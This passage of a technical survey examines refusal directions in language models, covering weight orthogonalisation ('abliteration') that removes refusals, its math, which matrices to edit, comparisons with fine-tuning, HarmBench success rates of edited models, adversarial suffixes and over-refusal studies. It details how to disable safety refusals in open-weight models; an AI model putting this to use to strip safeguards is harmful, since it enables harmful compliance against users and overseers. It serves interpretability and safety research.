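The condition on coverage also applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose feed-forward blocks contain many alternative networks. For GPT-OSS-20B, Yamaguchi and colleagues edited each expert's matrix separately, using the same direction for all of them. They treat the weight edit and run-time ablation as mathematically identical but point out that they pose different threats. Ablating activations requires control of the software that runs the model, whereas an edited model keeps its changed behaviour when it is copied.

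### Removing several directions

The algebra extends to $k$ directions at once. Put them in the columns of a matrix $R$, with each column of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so that $R^{\mathsf T}R = I$. The edit becomes

$$W' = (I - RR^{\mathsf T})W,$$

and $R^{\mathsf T}W' = R^{\mathsf T}W - R^{\mathsf T}W = 0$. The subtracted part $RR^{\mathsf T}W$ has rank at most $k$. The induction goes through unchanged with $P = I - RR^{\mathsf T}$.

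In the toy example, removing $(0, 0, 1)$ as a second direction leaves the columns $(-0.32, 0.24, 0)$ and $(1.28, -0.96, 0)$. Both are multiples of $(-0.8, 0.6, 0)$, the only direction in which the matrix can still write. A stream with thousands of numbers has many more independent directions, but removing each one still leaves blocks with one fewer way to pass on information.

Directions that are subtracted separately must be at right angles to each other, or the part they share is removed twice. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ span the whole plane, so removing both should turn any vector in it into zero. But subtracting the two projections of $(1, 0)$ separately gives $(1, 0) - (1, 0) - (0.36, 0.48) = (-0.36, -0.48)$. The fix is to replace the second direction with its component at right angles to the first, here $(0, 0.8)$, and rescale that to length 1.

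*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) applies the same operation to the directions themselves to reduce over-refusal. It takes a direction for refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful, removes the part that lies along the direction for refusals of harmful prompts, and edits the weights with the remainder. A coefficient sets how much of the shared part to remove. When all of it was removed, the edited Llama 2 7B still would not explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. The model explained it when the edit kept more of the shared part, but compliance with harmful requests also rose across the four models tested. It rose slowly in Llama 2 13B, which suggests that the two directions overlapped less in that model.

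*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports that adding a second direction to the ordinary edit made little difference in one large model, and that removing a random direction from all the writing matrices did not change refusals.

### How the edit differs from fine-tuning

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning on harmful examples removes refusals. Fine-tuning needs harmful requests paired with compliant replies, and it adjusts the weights step by step to make those replies more likely. Weight orthogonalisation uses two sets of prompts without replies, and the formula gives the new weights directly.

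Arditi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for comparison, using a common technique that, like the edit, restricts the change in each matrix to a low rank. In fine-tuning, training determines which directions change, and the researchers get no explanation of what those directions do. The edit subtracts only along a single direction that they chose and tested beforehand.

Fine-tuning removed refusals slightly more thoroughly than ablation. It lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal score to 0.00 and its safety score to 0.08, compared with 0.01 and 0.15 for ablation. It also disturbed the model more, raising the loss on the unmodified model's replies to harmless prompts from 0.195 to 0.273, compared with 0.213 for ablation. These results come from one model and one training set, so the size of the difference may differ for others.

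*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that had been made to comply with harmful requests by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or the weight edit. All the versions scored near the maximum for harmful compliance. The fine-tuned models had largely lost the ability to judge whether a harmful request broke safety policy and whether an assistant should refuse it. The edited Llama judged almost as well as the original, and the edited Qwen fell in between. Fine-tuning also changed the models' internal representations the most. An edited model may therefore still recognise that a request is harmful while complying with it, as we would expect if the edit removes something between recognising harm and refusing. The difference between Llama and Qwen shows that the edit does not preserve this recognition equally well in every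 model.

### Whether zero is a neutral value

Weight orthogonalisation, like ablation at run time, sets the component along $\hat r$ to zero for every prompt. It therefore also changes the activations of harmless prompts, whose component along $\hat r$ averages 2.8 in the toy example.

Marshall and colleagues trace the problem to an ambiguity in the idea that models represent concepts as directions. To say how strongly an activation $x$ expresses a concept with direction $r$, we need a reference point $x_0$ at which the strength counts as zero:

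$$\alpha(x) = \frac{r^{\mathsf T}(x - x_0)}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

Directional ablation uses the zero vector as the reference point $x_0$, so $\alpha$ is a linear function of $x$. With any other reference point, $\alpha$ also has a constant term, which makes it affine. Marshall and colleagues see no reason to favour the zero vector, because typical activations often lie far from it and most behaviours are normally present to some degree. They use the harmless mean $\nu$ instead.

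In the toy example, $r = (3, 4, 0)$. Measured from the zero vector, the harmless mean $(2, 2, 1)$ has a strength of $14/25 = 0.56$ and the harmful mean $(5, 6, 1)$ has a strength of $39/25 = 1.56$. Measured from $\nu$, the strengths are 0 and 1. Ablation moves every prompt to $-0.56$ on this second scale, which is below the harmless mean by more than half the distance between the two means.

The affine edit adds two terms to ablation, $\hat r\hat r^{\mathsf T}\nu$ and $\alpha r$, which Marshall and colleagues derive from two requirements. The edited activations should have the harmless mean at $\alpha = 0$, which fixes the constant term, and the harmful mean at $\alpha = 1$, which sets the length of $r$ to the distance between the two means. Activation addition also adds $\alpha r$, but without first removing the existing component along $r$.

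Two kinds of evidence support the affine account. First, the affine edit made behaviour depend more on $\alpha$ and less on the prompt, even in models where no method fully controlled refusal. With plain addition, the same $\alpha$ could produce a refusal for a harmful prompt and an answer for a harmless one, because the result also depended on where the activation started. The second kind of evidence comes from the recurrent RWKV model, the only network for which Marshall and colleagues report nonsensical output under ablation. Control was still imperfect, and preliminary tests of a more elaborate way to erase the concept brought no improvement.

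In the transformers that Arditi and colleagues tested, ablation did little damage, so zero can be close enough to neutral in practice. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation changed the RWKV model much more drastically than Llama 2. The main factor is the size of the harmless component. Ablation moves the harmless mean by $|\hat r^{\mathsf T}\nu|$ and subtracting $r$ moves it by $\lVert r\rVert$, so ablation is the smaller change only if $|\hat r^{\mathsf T}\nu| < \lVert r\rVert$. Ablation can also make transformers collapse. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) ablated a direction only in the last layer, where activations cluster far from zero. This also altered replies to harmless prompts, and Gemma 2 9B began repeating itself on half of its prompts.

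Editing the matrices alone cannot supply the constant term, because a matrix maps a zero input to a zero output and so cannot add the same vector regardless of input. This is why Glass and colleagues say that activation addition cannot be absorbed into the weights. Arditi and colleagues note that a bias can hold such a constant, so Glass and colleagues' claim holds for weight matrices but not for all parameters.

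### Refusals that survive the edit

Arditi and colleagues also tested edited models on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests with a classifier that decides whether a reply carries the request out. They used 159 requests and report the attack success rate, which is the share of replies that did so. HarmBench specifies each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, but the researchers also ran the edited models without one. The results are for chat models from 2023 and are mainly of historical interest as success rates:

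| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made a difference of 57 points for Llama 2 7B but no clear difference for Qwen 7B, where the gap of 4.4 points is within the sampling error for 159 requests.

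The difference between Llama 2 and Qwen does not seem to come mainly from the wording of their default system prompts. Llama 2's prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's contains only a statement that the model is a helpful assistant. But when Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, the success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% for the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% for the 14B model. Across 12 different system prompts, the rate averaged 30.0% for Llama 2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. They conclude that Llama 2 may respond more to system-level instructions, but say that confirming this would require a more systematic study.

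The equivalence proof implies that the component along $\hat r$ is zero at every position in the edited Llama 2, with or without a system prompt, so the system prompt must affect the reply in some other way. The model might decline through general instruction-following, because its instructions tell it to, or there might be a second refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues computed $\hat r$ from prompts without a system prompt, so they would have missed a direction that becomes active only when there is one. The success rates can't distinguish these explanations. They also measure harmful replies rather than refusals, so part of the gap may come from evasive or useless replies.

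Kabir and Tiganj found a similar pattern in newer models. When they put an instruction to reflect on safety standards before each harmful request, the edited models complied less. Compliance fell moderately in Qwen 2.5 and more in Llama 3.1. They edited only selected matrices, so some of the component along $\hat r$ may have remained, which makes their result weaker evidence for a separate route.

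Refusals can also return after the edit. Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which lowered the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the edited models on a general instruction dataset in which about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. The average refusal rate rose to 61%, with a range of 45% to 86% across models. The same training raised the unedited models' average only from 90% to 94%, so a general increase in refusals does not fully explain the rise.

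Fine-tuning could have restored refusal by undoing the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues measured the size of $\hat r^{\mathsf T}W$, the row $(2.2, 1.2)$ in the toy example, which shows how strongly a matrix writes along $\hat r$. On average, the output projections regained only about 1% of the strength the edit had removed, even though the models again refused most harmful prompts. Glass and colleagues did not identify how the models now produced these refusals, and they did not remove the direction a second time to see whether the recovered refusals depended on it. Their result does not show whether fine-tuning built a new mechanism or strengthened one that the original model already had.

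## Why the attention and feed-forward outputs are edited

In each transformer layer, weight orthogonalisation edits just two matrices, the last one in the attention block and the last one in the feed-forward block, because only these add to the residual stream. The edit therefore works whichever block produces refusals. Researchers have tried to find out which block does, and their answers differ partly because they measured different things.

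### Reading and writing matrices

A matrix reads the residual stream if it takes the stream as input, and writes to it if the model adds its output to the stream. In an attention block, three matrices read. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions the block attends to, and the value matrix determines what information it takes from them. The output projection then writes the result. In the feed-forward blocks of Llama and most other current models, two matrices read, and the output projection, called the down-projection, writes. The embedding table writes the starting state, and the unembedding only reads. Arditi and colleagues also list, among the matrices that write, a table of position vectors that some older models add to the embeddings.

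The edit formula fits only the writing matrices. If the stream holds three numbers, each column of a writing matrix has three numbers and can have a component along $\hat r$. In a reading matrix $M$, each row has three numbers instead, so the corresponding edit would be $M' = M - M\hat r\hat r^{\mathsf T}$. The matrix's output would then no longer depend on the stream's component along $\hat r$. For example, the row $(1, 1, 0)$ has a dot product of 1.4 with $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Subtracting $1.4\,\hat r$ leaves $(0.16, -0.12, 0)$, whose dot product with $\hat r$ is 0.

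Editing every reading matrix would also stop most of the component's influence, but a Llama layer has five reading matrices and only two writing ones. The component would still affect the edited reading matrices through normalisation, because most models divide the stream by a measure of its size before a block reads it. In the toy example, the harmful mean $(5, 6, 1)$ has length 7.9, but only 1.1 without its component along $\hat r$. Dividing by length turns the third number into 0.13 with the component present and 0.93 without it, although that number has nothing to do with $\hat r$. Editing the writing matrices avoids this by keeping the component out of the stream.

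The stream is a sum, so its component along $\hat r$ is the sum of what each writer contributes. Suppose the toy means break down as follows:

| Written by | Harmful mean | Harmless mean |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Attention blocks | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Total | 7.8 | 2.8 |

If the feed-forward blocks wrote the same amount as before, editing only the attention outputs would leave 4.8 for harmful prompts and 1.6 for harmless ones, so most of the difference would remain. In a real model, the feed-forward blocks would read a changed stream, so they might write less, if they were responding to what attention wrote, or more. The effect of a partial edit is therefore hard to predict from the contributions in the unedited model.

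An unedited embedding probably matters least. The last template token is the same in every prompt, so its embedding always contributes the same amount along $\hat r$. The user's words have different embeddings, and attention can read their components along $\hat r$ and pass on the information in other directions. But *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested edits that covered only the attention and feed-forward outputs, and one of them lowered refusals of harmful prompts in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from 76.8% to 3.9%. At least in that model, refusals depended little on what the embedding contributed.

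### Which blocks write the signal

Direct feature attribution measures how much one component of the network writes along a chosen direction. If $c(x)$ is the vector that the component adds to the stream, its attribution is the projection

$$\mathrm{DFA}_c(x) = \hat r^{\mathsf T} c(x).$$

The table above gives attributions for whole groups of blocks, but the method also works for individual attention heads. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own attention pattern and its own columns of the output projection. The block's output is the sum of the heads' outputs, so each head has its own attribution.

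Arditi and colleagues applied this to Qwen 1.8B to study an adversarial suffix, a string that makes the model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. They ran 128 requests that the model normally refuses, each on its own, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, they examined the eight heads with the highest attribution on harmful requests. With the adversarial suffix, these heads wrote much less along $\hat r$, and the stream's cosine with $\hat r$ fell to about the level of harmless requests. With the random suffix, the cosine stayed high. The heads normally attended to the request, but their attention shifted to the adversarial suffix when it was present.

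The result links particular heads to the signal, in one model and for one suffix. It identifies the eight heads that contribute most but not their share of the total, and the feed-forward blocks could contribute as much or more. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) also identifies heads that support refusal, in a model that can answer with or without written reasoning. When reasoning is off, these heads attend to the empty space where the reasoning would go. They are mostly in the lower layers, and intervening on them confirmed that they help maintain refusals.

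An attribution also leaves out indirect effects. If a head writes in some other direction, and this causes a later feed-forward block to write along $\hat r$, the whole attribution goes to the block and none to the head.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found evidence for this kind of division of labour in 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They asked separately whether a block's output contains information about harm and whether adding that output makes a refusal more likely. To answer the first question, they trained probes on the outputs. In all 36 models, the probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better from attention outputs than from feed-forward outputs, with the largest gap in early layers.

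For the second question, they converted the stream $h$ into scores for words, as if the model ended at that point, and compared a set $\mathcal R$ of refusal words with a set $\mathcal C$ of compliance words:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{w\in\mathcal R} e^{z_w(h)} - \log\sum_{w\in\mathcal C} e^{z_w(h)}.$$

Here $z_w(h)$ is the score of word $w$. The change in this quantity when a block adds its output measures how far the block pushes the model towards refusal. Weng and colleagues subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones, so a block that pushes equally towards refusal on every prompt scores zero.

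Added up over the layers, the feed-forward blocks pushed harder towards refusal than the attention blocks in all 18 chat models. Post-training increased the feed-forward total in every pair but the attention total in only 12. It did not consistently make harm easier to detect, which fits the finding by Arditi and colleagues that base models already distinguish harmful prompts along the chat models' refusal directions. Two further measures compare the blocks before and after post-training:

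| Measure | Attention, base | Attention, chat | Feed-forward, base | Feed-forward, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes against refusal, relative to pushes towards it | 1.66 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Preference for refusal words over control words | 0.77 | 1.63 | 1.10 | 4.20 |

Even in chat models, attention blocks pushed against refusal slightly more than towards it, while feed-forward blocks clearly pushed more towards it. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23% of the feed-forward push towards refusal in base models and 64% in chat models. In six models that reason before they answer, harm remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but the feed-forward blocks pushed strongly towards refusal only where the visible answer began.

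The head analysis in Qwen 1.8B measured a different quantity, so these findings do not necessarily contradict it. A component along $\hat r$ in the middle of the network may carry little information about the next word until later blocks convert it into one. A measure based on words therefore favours late blocks and may partly record the choice of an opening such as "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues excluded directions from the last layers for a similar reason. Both results would hold if attention heads wrote much of the component along $\hat r$ and late feed-forward blocks turned it into the wording of a refusal.

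An intervention by Weng and colleagues supports that order of events. They changed the output of early attention blocks, which shifted the final refusal score. Resetting the later feed-forward outputs to their original values then removed much of the shift, while resetting later attention outputs removed much less. But they did not measure projections onto $\hat r$, so the experiment does not show that the signal passed along that direction.

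Refusal directions also exist in networks without attention. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, took a refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B, rotated it to match the activations of Falcon-Mamba, and removed it from that model, which carries information between positions through a running state instead of attention. Falcon-Mamba's rate of harmful replies rose from 10.5% to 44.0%, compared with 9.0% for a random direction. In Zamba2, which has both Mamba and attention blocks, removing the direction from the Mamba outputs raised the rate from 8.9% to 93.3%, compared with 22.8% for a random direction. Removing it from the attention outputs raised the rate only to 16.7%, which was not clearly distinguishable from no effect.

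Bosco and Srinivasan instead added the direction in two transformers, to restore refusals under a prompt that normally gets the model to comply. In Mistral 7B, adding it to the feed-forward output lowered harmful replies from 100% to 0%, while adding it to the attention output lowered them only to 85%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two worked about equally well, lowering the rate from 27.5% to 2.5% and 0%. These are the best results among those where the text stayed coherent. They show that the model responds to the direction when it is added at either place, but not that the feed-forward blocks normally write it.

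Where a vector enters the stream mattered little. With the direction and the size of the push held fixed, adding it to the block output or to the stream gave the same 6.0% rate of harmful replies in Falcon-Mamba, and rates of 15.0% and 23.0% in Mistral, a difference within the margin of error. This is expected, because adding a vector to a block's output just before it joins the stream gives the same total as adding it just afterwards. Where the researchers estimated the direction did matter. At the same strength, a direction computed from the stream made Falcon-Mamba produce broken text. Such directions can work, since Arditi and colleagues steered 13 models with them, and Bosco and Srinivasan also found a narrow range of small pushes in which they worked.

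### How much of the network refusals depend on

The evidence so far concerns whole blocks and heads. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the smallest set of weights that refusals need and ordinary tasks do not, in the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. They estimated the importance of each weight from how much the loss $\mathcal L$ would change if the weight were zero:

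$$I(W_{ij}) = \left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

They averaged this score over refusals of harmful requests and, separately, over answers to ordinary instructions. They then removed weights that scored high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. After they removed less than 3% of the 7B model's weights, nearly all of its replies to harmful requests contained no refusal phrases, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally.

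Wei and colleagues made a similar comparison for the directions in which each matrix writes its output. Let $\Pi^s$ be the projection onto a matrix's main output directions during refusals and $\Pi^u$ the projection onto its main output directions during ordinary answers. The part they removed was

$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\, W,$$

which keeps what refusals use and takes out what ordinary answers use as well. Fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions, or about 2.5%, were enough to remove most refusals with little loss of accuracy. Without the separation, the result was much worse. Removing only the single direction most important for refusals lowered accuracy to 0.38, because ordinary answers relied on it too.

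This 2.5% does not mean that refusal has 100 directions in the residual stream, because Wei and colleagues chose directions separately for each matrix, including matrices that take the stream as input. Some of these directions may serve the same function at different stages. They looked for the directions in which a matrix's output is largest during refusals, whereas weight orthogonalisation uses a single direction throughout, the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts.

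They also found that the weights and directions important for refusals overlapped less with those for ordinary tasks in feed-forward layers than in attention layers. More than half of the attention heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, but removing the most accurate heads stopped refusals less efficiently than removing the selected weights. A head that detects harm therefore need not be one that refusals depend on. These results all come from Llama 2, and Young suggests that newer models may spread safety more widely across their weights.

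### Shared and routed experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller networks, called experts, replace the single feed-forward network in most layers. A router reads the residual stream at each token and gives every expert a score. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores, which saves computation. Some designs add a shared expert that processes every token. With a shared expert $E_{\text{sh}}$, the layer adds

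$$y = E_{\text{sh}}(x) + \sum_{e\in T(x)} g_e(x)\,E_e(x)$$

to the stream, where $T(x)$ is the set of experts that the router selects and $g_e(x)$ is the weight it gives to expert $e$.

The router reads from the residual stream but doesn't write to it, so an edit to the writing matrices leaves the router's weights unchanged. Each expert has its own down-projection, and editing all of them removes the layer's whole output along $\hat r$. If the edit misses some experts, a token sent only to edited experts gains no component along $\hat r$, but another token in the same prompt may go to an unedited expert and gain one.

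A shared expert seems well suited to carry a refusal signal because it processes every token. Harmful requests cover many subjects, and the signal has to appear for all of them. If the routed experts carried it, every expert likely to receive the relevant tokens would have to learn to write it, whereas a shared expert could learn it once. The same applies to attention, which also processes every token.

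However, a router does not necessarily divide work by the subject of the request, which weakens the argument. The model forms much of the decision at the template tokens, which the router may send to the same few experts in every prompt. Those experts could carry the signal as easily as a shared expert. The router might also respond to signs of harm already in the stream and send tokens from harmful requests to particular experts.

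There is little evidence on this point. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a direction in GPT-OSS-20B whose removal reduced refusals. That model has only routed experts, so a model can have a refusal direction without a shared expert. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) examined edited versions of two mixture-of-experts models from the Gemma and Qwen families. In a check with six prompts, the edited models refused 0% to 17% of them, while the originals refused nearly all. The check only confirmed that the edit had worked, so it does not indicate which experts had carried the signal. Measuring attribution separately for shared and routed experts would test the idea, but the experiments described above treat each feed-forward block as a whole.

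### Why an edit can be incomplete

Even when an edit covers every output projection, a component along $\hat r$ can return through normalisation. Most models normalise the stream before it enters a block, which does not cause this problem. Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 also normalise each block's output before adding it to the stream. This second normalisation divides the output by its overall size and multiplies each number by a separate learned factor, called a gain. If the gains differ, they change the direction of the output.

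If the edited matrix produces $(-0.32, 0.24, 0)$, which is at right angles to $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the gains are $(1, 2, 1)$, the gains turn the output into $(-0.32, 0.48, 0)$. Its component along $\hat r$ is $0.6 \times (-0.32) + 0.8 \times 0.48 = 0.192$. The same gains turn the unedited output, $(1, 2, 0)$, into $(1, 4, 0)$, whose component along $\hat r$ is 3.8. Only about 5% of the component seems to have returned.

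The division by size makes the leak larger, however, because the edit shortened this output from 2.24 to 0.4 and normalisation scales it back up to a standard size. Dividing by the root mean square of the three numbers, as these models do, gives final components of 2.94 for the unedited output and 0.83 for the edited one, so about 28% returns. The toy example exaggerates the effect because nearly all of the original output lay along $\hat r$. In a real model, a single direction usually makes up a much smaller part of a block's output, so the edit shortens the output less. If all the gains were equal, nothing would leak.

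Run-time ablation removes the component after normalisation, so it is not equivalent to the weight edit in these four models. The two Gemma models that Arditi and colleagues tested were from an earlier generation without this output normalisation.

Young tested how much the leak matters. Accounting for the gains lowered the refusal rate on 972 harmful prompts by a further 3.1 points in OLMo 2, 4.2 in Gemma 2, 7.5 in Olmo 3.1 and 19.9 in Gemma 4. All four changes are in the expected direction, but the evidence for each model alone is weak. When Young repeated edits on two smaller models, the refusal rate typically varied by about 9 points between runs. The edit also lowered Gemma 4's average capability score by 21.4 points, so damage to the model may account for some of its fall in refusals. Olmo 3.1 still refused 57.5% of the prompts afterwards, so normalisation explains only a small part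 of why it kept refusing.

Another possible reason is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for something missing from earlier ones. Young cites ablation studies that found this, including McGrath et al. (2023). Self-repair happens while the model processes a single prompt and needs no further training, unlike the return of refusals that Glass et al. observed after fine-tuning.

Self-repair is easy to confuse with incomplete coverage. Suppose an early block normally writes 3 along $\hat r$, a later block writes 2, and only the early block is edited. If the later block still writes 2, the edit's coverage was incomplete, but if it now writes 4, it is also compensating for the edit. Comparing the later block's attribution before and after the edit would distinguish the two cases.

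After a complete edit, no block can write along $\hat r$, so any compensation must use other directions, and attribution along $\hat r$ would miss it. The refusals that the edited Llama 2 models still gave under a system prompt might be an example, but they might equally come from a route that was active before the edit. Young lists self-repair as one reason a model might keep refusing after its refusal direction is removed, but does not measure it.

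## What the direction stands for

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect and left open what it represents. The harmful prompts used to define it differ from the harmless ones in content, but the model also declines them, and it does so in the role of a responsible assistant. The direction could therefore stand for harm, for that role, or for declining for any reason. Losing the representation of harm would leave a model unable to tell dangerous requests from safe ones, while losing only the tendency to decline would make it comply with requests it still recognised as dangerous. Kabir and Tiganj's edited Llama 3.1 complied with harmful requests but still judged them almost as well as the original, which is consistent with losing only the tendency to decline.

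### Harm and refusal

To separate harm from refusal, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last template token before the reply in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Refusal depends partly on the template tokens. When the researchers left them out, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format.

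Harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmless prompts that it answers cannot show what a position encodes, because harm and refusal go together in both. The researchers therefore looked at harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. They gave each activation $h$ the score

$$s(h) = \cos\big(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}\big),$$

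where each $\mu$ is the mean activation for one of the two ordinary groups. A positive score means that $h$ is closer to the refused harmful prompts. At the end of the message, harmful prompts mostly scored positive even if the model went on to answer them, and harmless prompts mostly scored negative even if it refused them. At the last template token the signs were reversed, although in Llama 2 this happened only in later layers. The end of the message thus groups prompts mainly by harm, and the last template token groups them mainly by the model's decision.

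The researchers then subtracted the mean activation for harmless prompts from the mean for harmful ones at the end of the message to get a harmfulness direction, and did the same with answered and refused prompts at the last template token to get a refusal direction. The cosine between the two directions was about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one can make a model refuse harmless requests, so a causal test that distinguishes them needs a task in which recognising harm leads to agreement instead of refusal. The researchers created one by asking after each instruction whether it could cause harm, and having the model answer "Certainly" or "No".

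For harmless instructions, where the correct answer is "No", adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "Certainly", as expected if the model now classified the instruction as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. Subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly" for harmless instructions, even though nothing had made them look more harmful.

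These results are good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm. They are weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" can mean that a request is harmless but also suits a refusal. A direction that slightly raised the judged harm but strongly favoured "No" would also have left the answer unchanged. The two directions also differ in token position and in the prompts they contrast, so the test does not show which difference matters.

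A model sometimes answers a harmful request without detecting the harm. Among the harmful requests that each model had answered, a classifier based on the end-of-message score labelled 94% as harmful for Llama 2, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. The latter two models seem to have answered many of these requests because they did not detect the harm. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on up to 400 harmful requests with compliant replies, its score on harmful prompts barely changed. Kabir and Tiganj, by contrast, found that fine-tuned models had largely lost the ability to judge harmful requests. Both findings could be true, because a model's activations may still separate harmful from harmless prompts after that difference stops affecting its answers.

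Sparse autoencoders provide another way to look for separate representations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0.$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, which researchers interpret by looking at prompts where its weight $z_j$ is large. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* cites Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), whose *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that harm and refusal have separate features. The harm features often correspond to particular dangerous words rather than to a general concept of harm. A feature for "kill", for example, would also be active in a question about how to kill the lights.

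### The model's persona

A chat model's replies also depend on the persona it adopts. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied how persona interacts with refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave each model instructions that encouraged or discouraged compliance and used the difference in mean activations as a compliant-persona direction. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, or angles of about 100 and 106 degrees. The refusal direction was also nearly at right angles to a direction for the default assistant persona, with cosines of −0.12 and −0.06, so it does not simply represent the assistant's role.

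Adding the compliant-persona direction lowered refusals of 313 harmful prompts from 97% to 2% in Llama and from 69% to 32% in Qwen. In Llama, only 42% of the replies complied, and 56% were incoherent or leaked only part of an answer. Zhong and Li argue that the persona direction cannot simply cancel the refusal direction $\hat r$, because the two are far from opposite. But the effect also depends on the length of the added vector. With a cosine of −0.18, adding a vector 10 units long lowers the component along $\hat r$ by 1.8, which could matter if that component is normally small.

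"Downstream" means later in the network. Following earlier work, Zhong and Li divide refusal into three stages: the model detects harm, gathers the evidence along the refusal direction, and turns the result into words in its late layers. They conclude that persona acts at the last stage, where it determines whether a refusal signal the model has already computed reaches the reply. Persona is therefore downstream of the refusal signal but upstream of the refusal itself.

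To locate this effect, they added the persona direction at one late layer. They then added the refusal direction or removed the persona direction at various layers and measured how often the models refused:

| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at an earlier layer | 2.6% | 23.0% |
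| Persona added, refusal direction added two layers later | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, then removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then removed four layers later | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Adding the refusal direction after the persona restored some or all refusals, but adding it before the persona did not. However, the early addition may have disrupted the models in some other way. In Llama, one automatic judge rated 98% of the resulting replies unsafe, but by another measure they contained almost no harmful information.

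Part of the pattern also follows from the choice of layer. Removing the persona direction at the layer where the researchers had added it mostly cancels the addition. Removing it two layers earlier, before they had added it, made little difference. The removals at later layers are more informative, and they suggest that the added persona has much of its effect within about four layers. None of the reported conditions removes the persona direction from an unsteered model, so the experiment shows that an added persona can suppress refusals, but not that ordinary refusals depend on the model's persona.

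### Other reasons for declining

If the refusal direction stood for declining in general, prompts that a model declines for different reasons should give much the same direction. Joad and colleagues tested this with 11 groups of prompts in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven groups concern safety or policy. The other four contain requests that treat the model as a person, require an ability it lacks, leave out necessary information, or have no definite answer. They computed a difference in means for each group, using the same pool of harmless prompts for ten of the 11.

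In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, with the highest between crime and hate speech. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because a group's direction barely depends on which of its prompts are sampled. Using the same harmless prompts for every group probably makes the groups look more alike than they are, since anything distinctive about those prompts contributes to all ten directions.

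The researchers also removed a direction derived from safety prompts and measured how many requests the models still declined. The table sets these rates beside each group's cosine with the direction for general harm in Gemma:

| Group | Cosine with general harm | Still declined, Gemma | Still declined, Llama | Still declined, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 1.00 | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| Crime | 0.73 | 0% | 11% | 4% |
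| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Safety concerns, from another dataset | 0.66 | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| XSTest | 0.63 | 4% | 30% | 6% |
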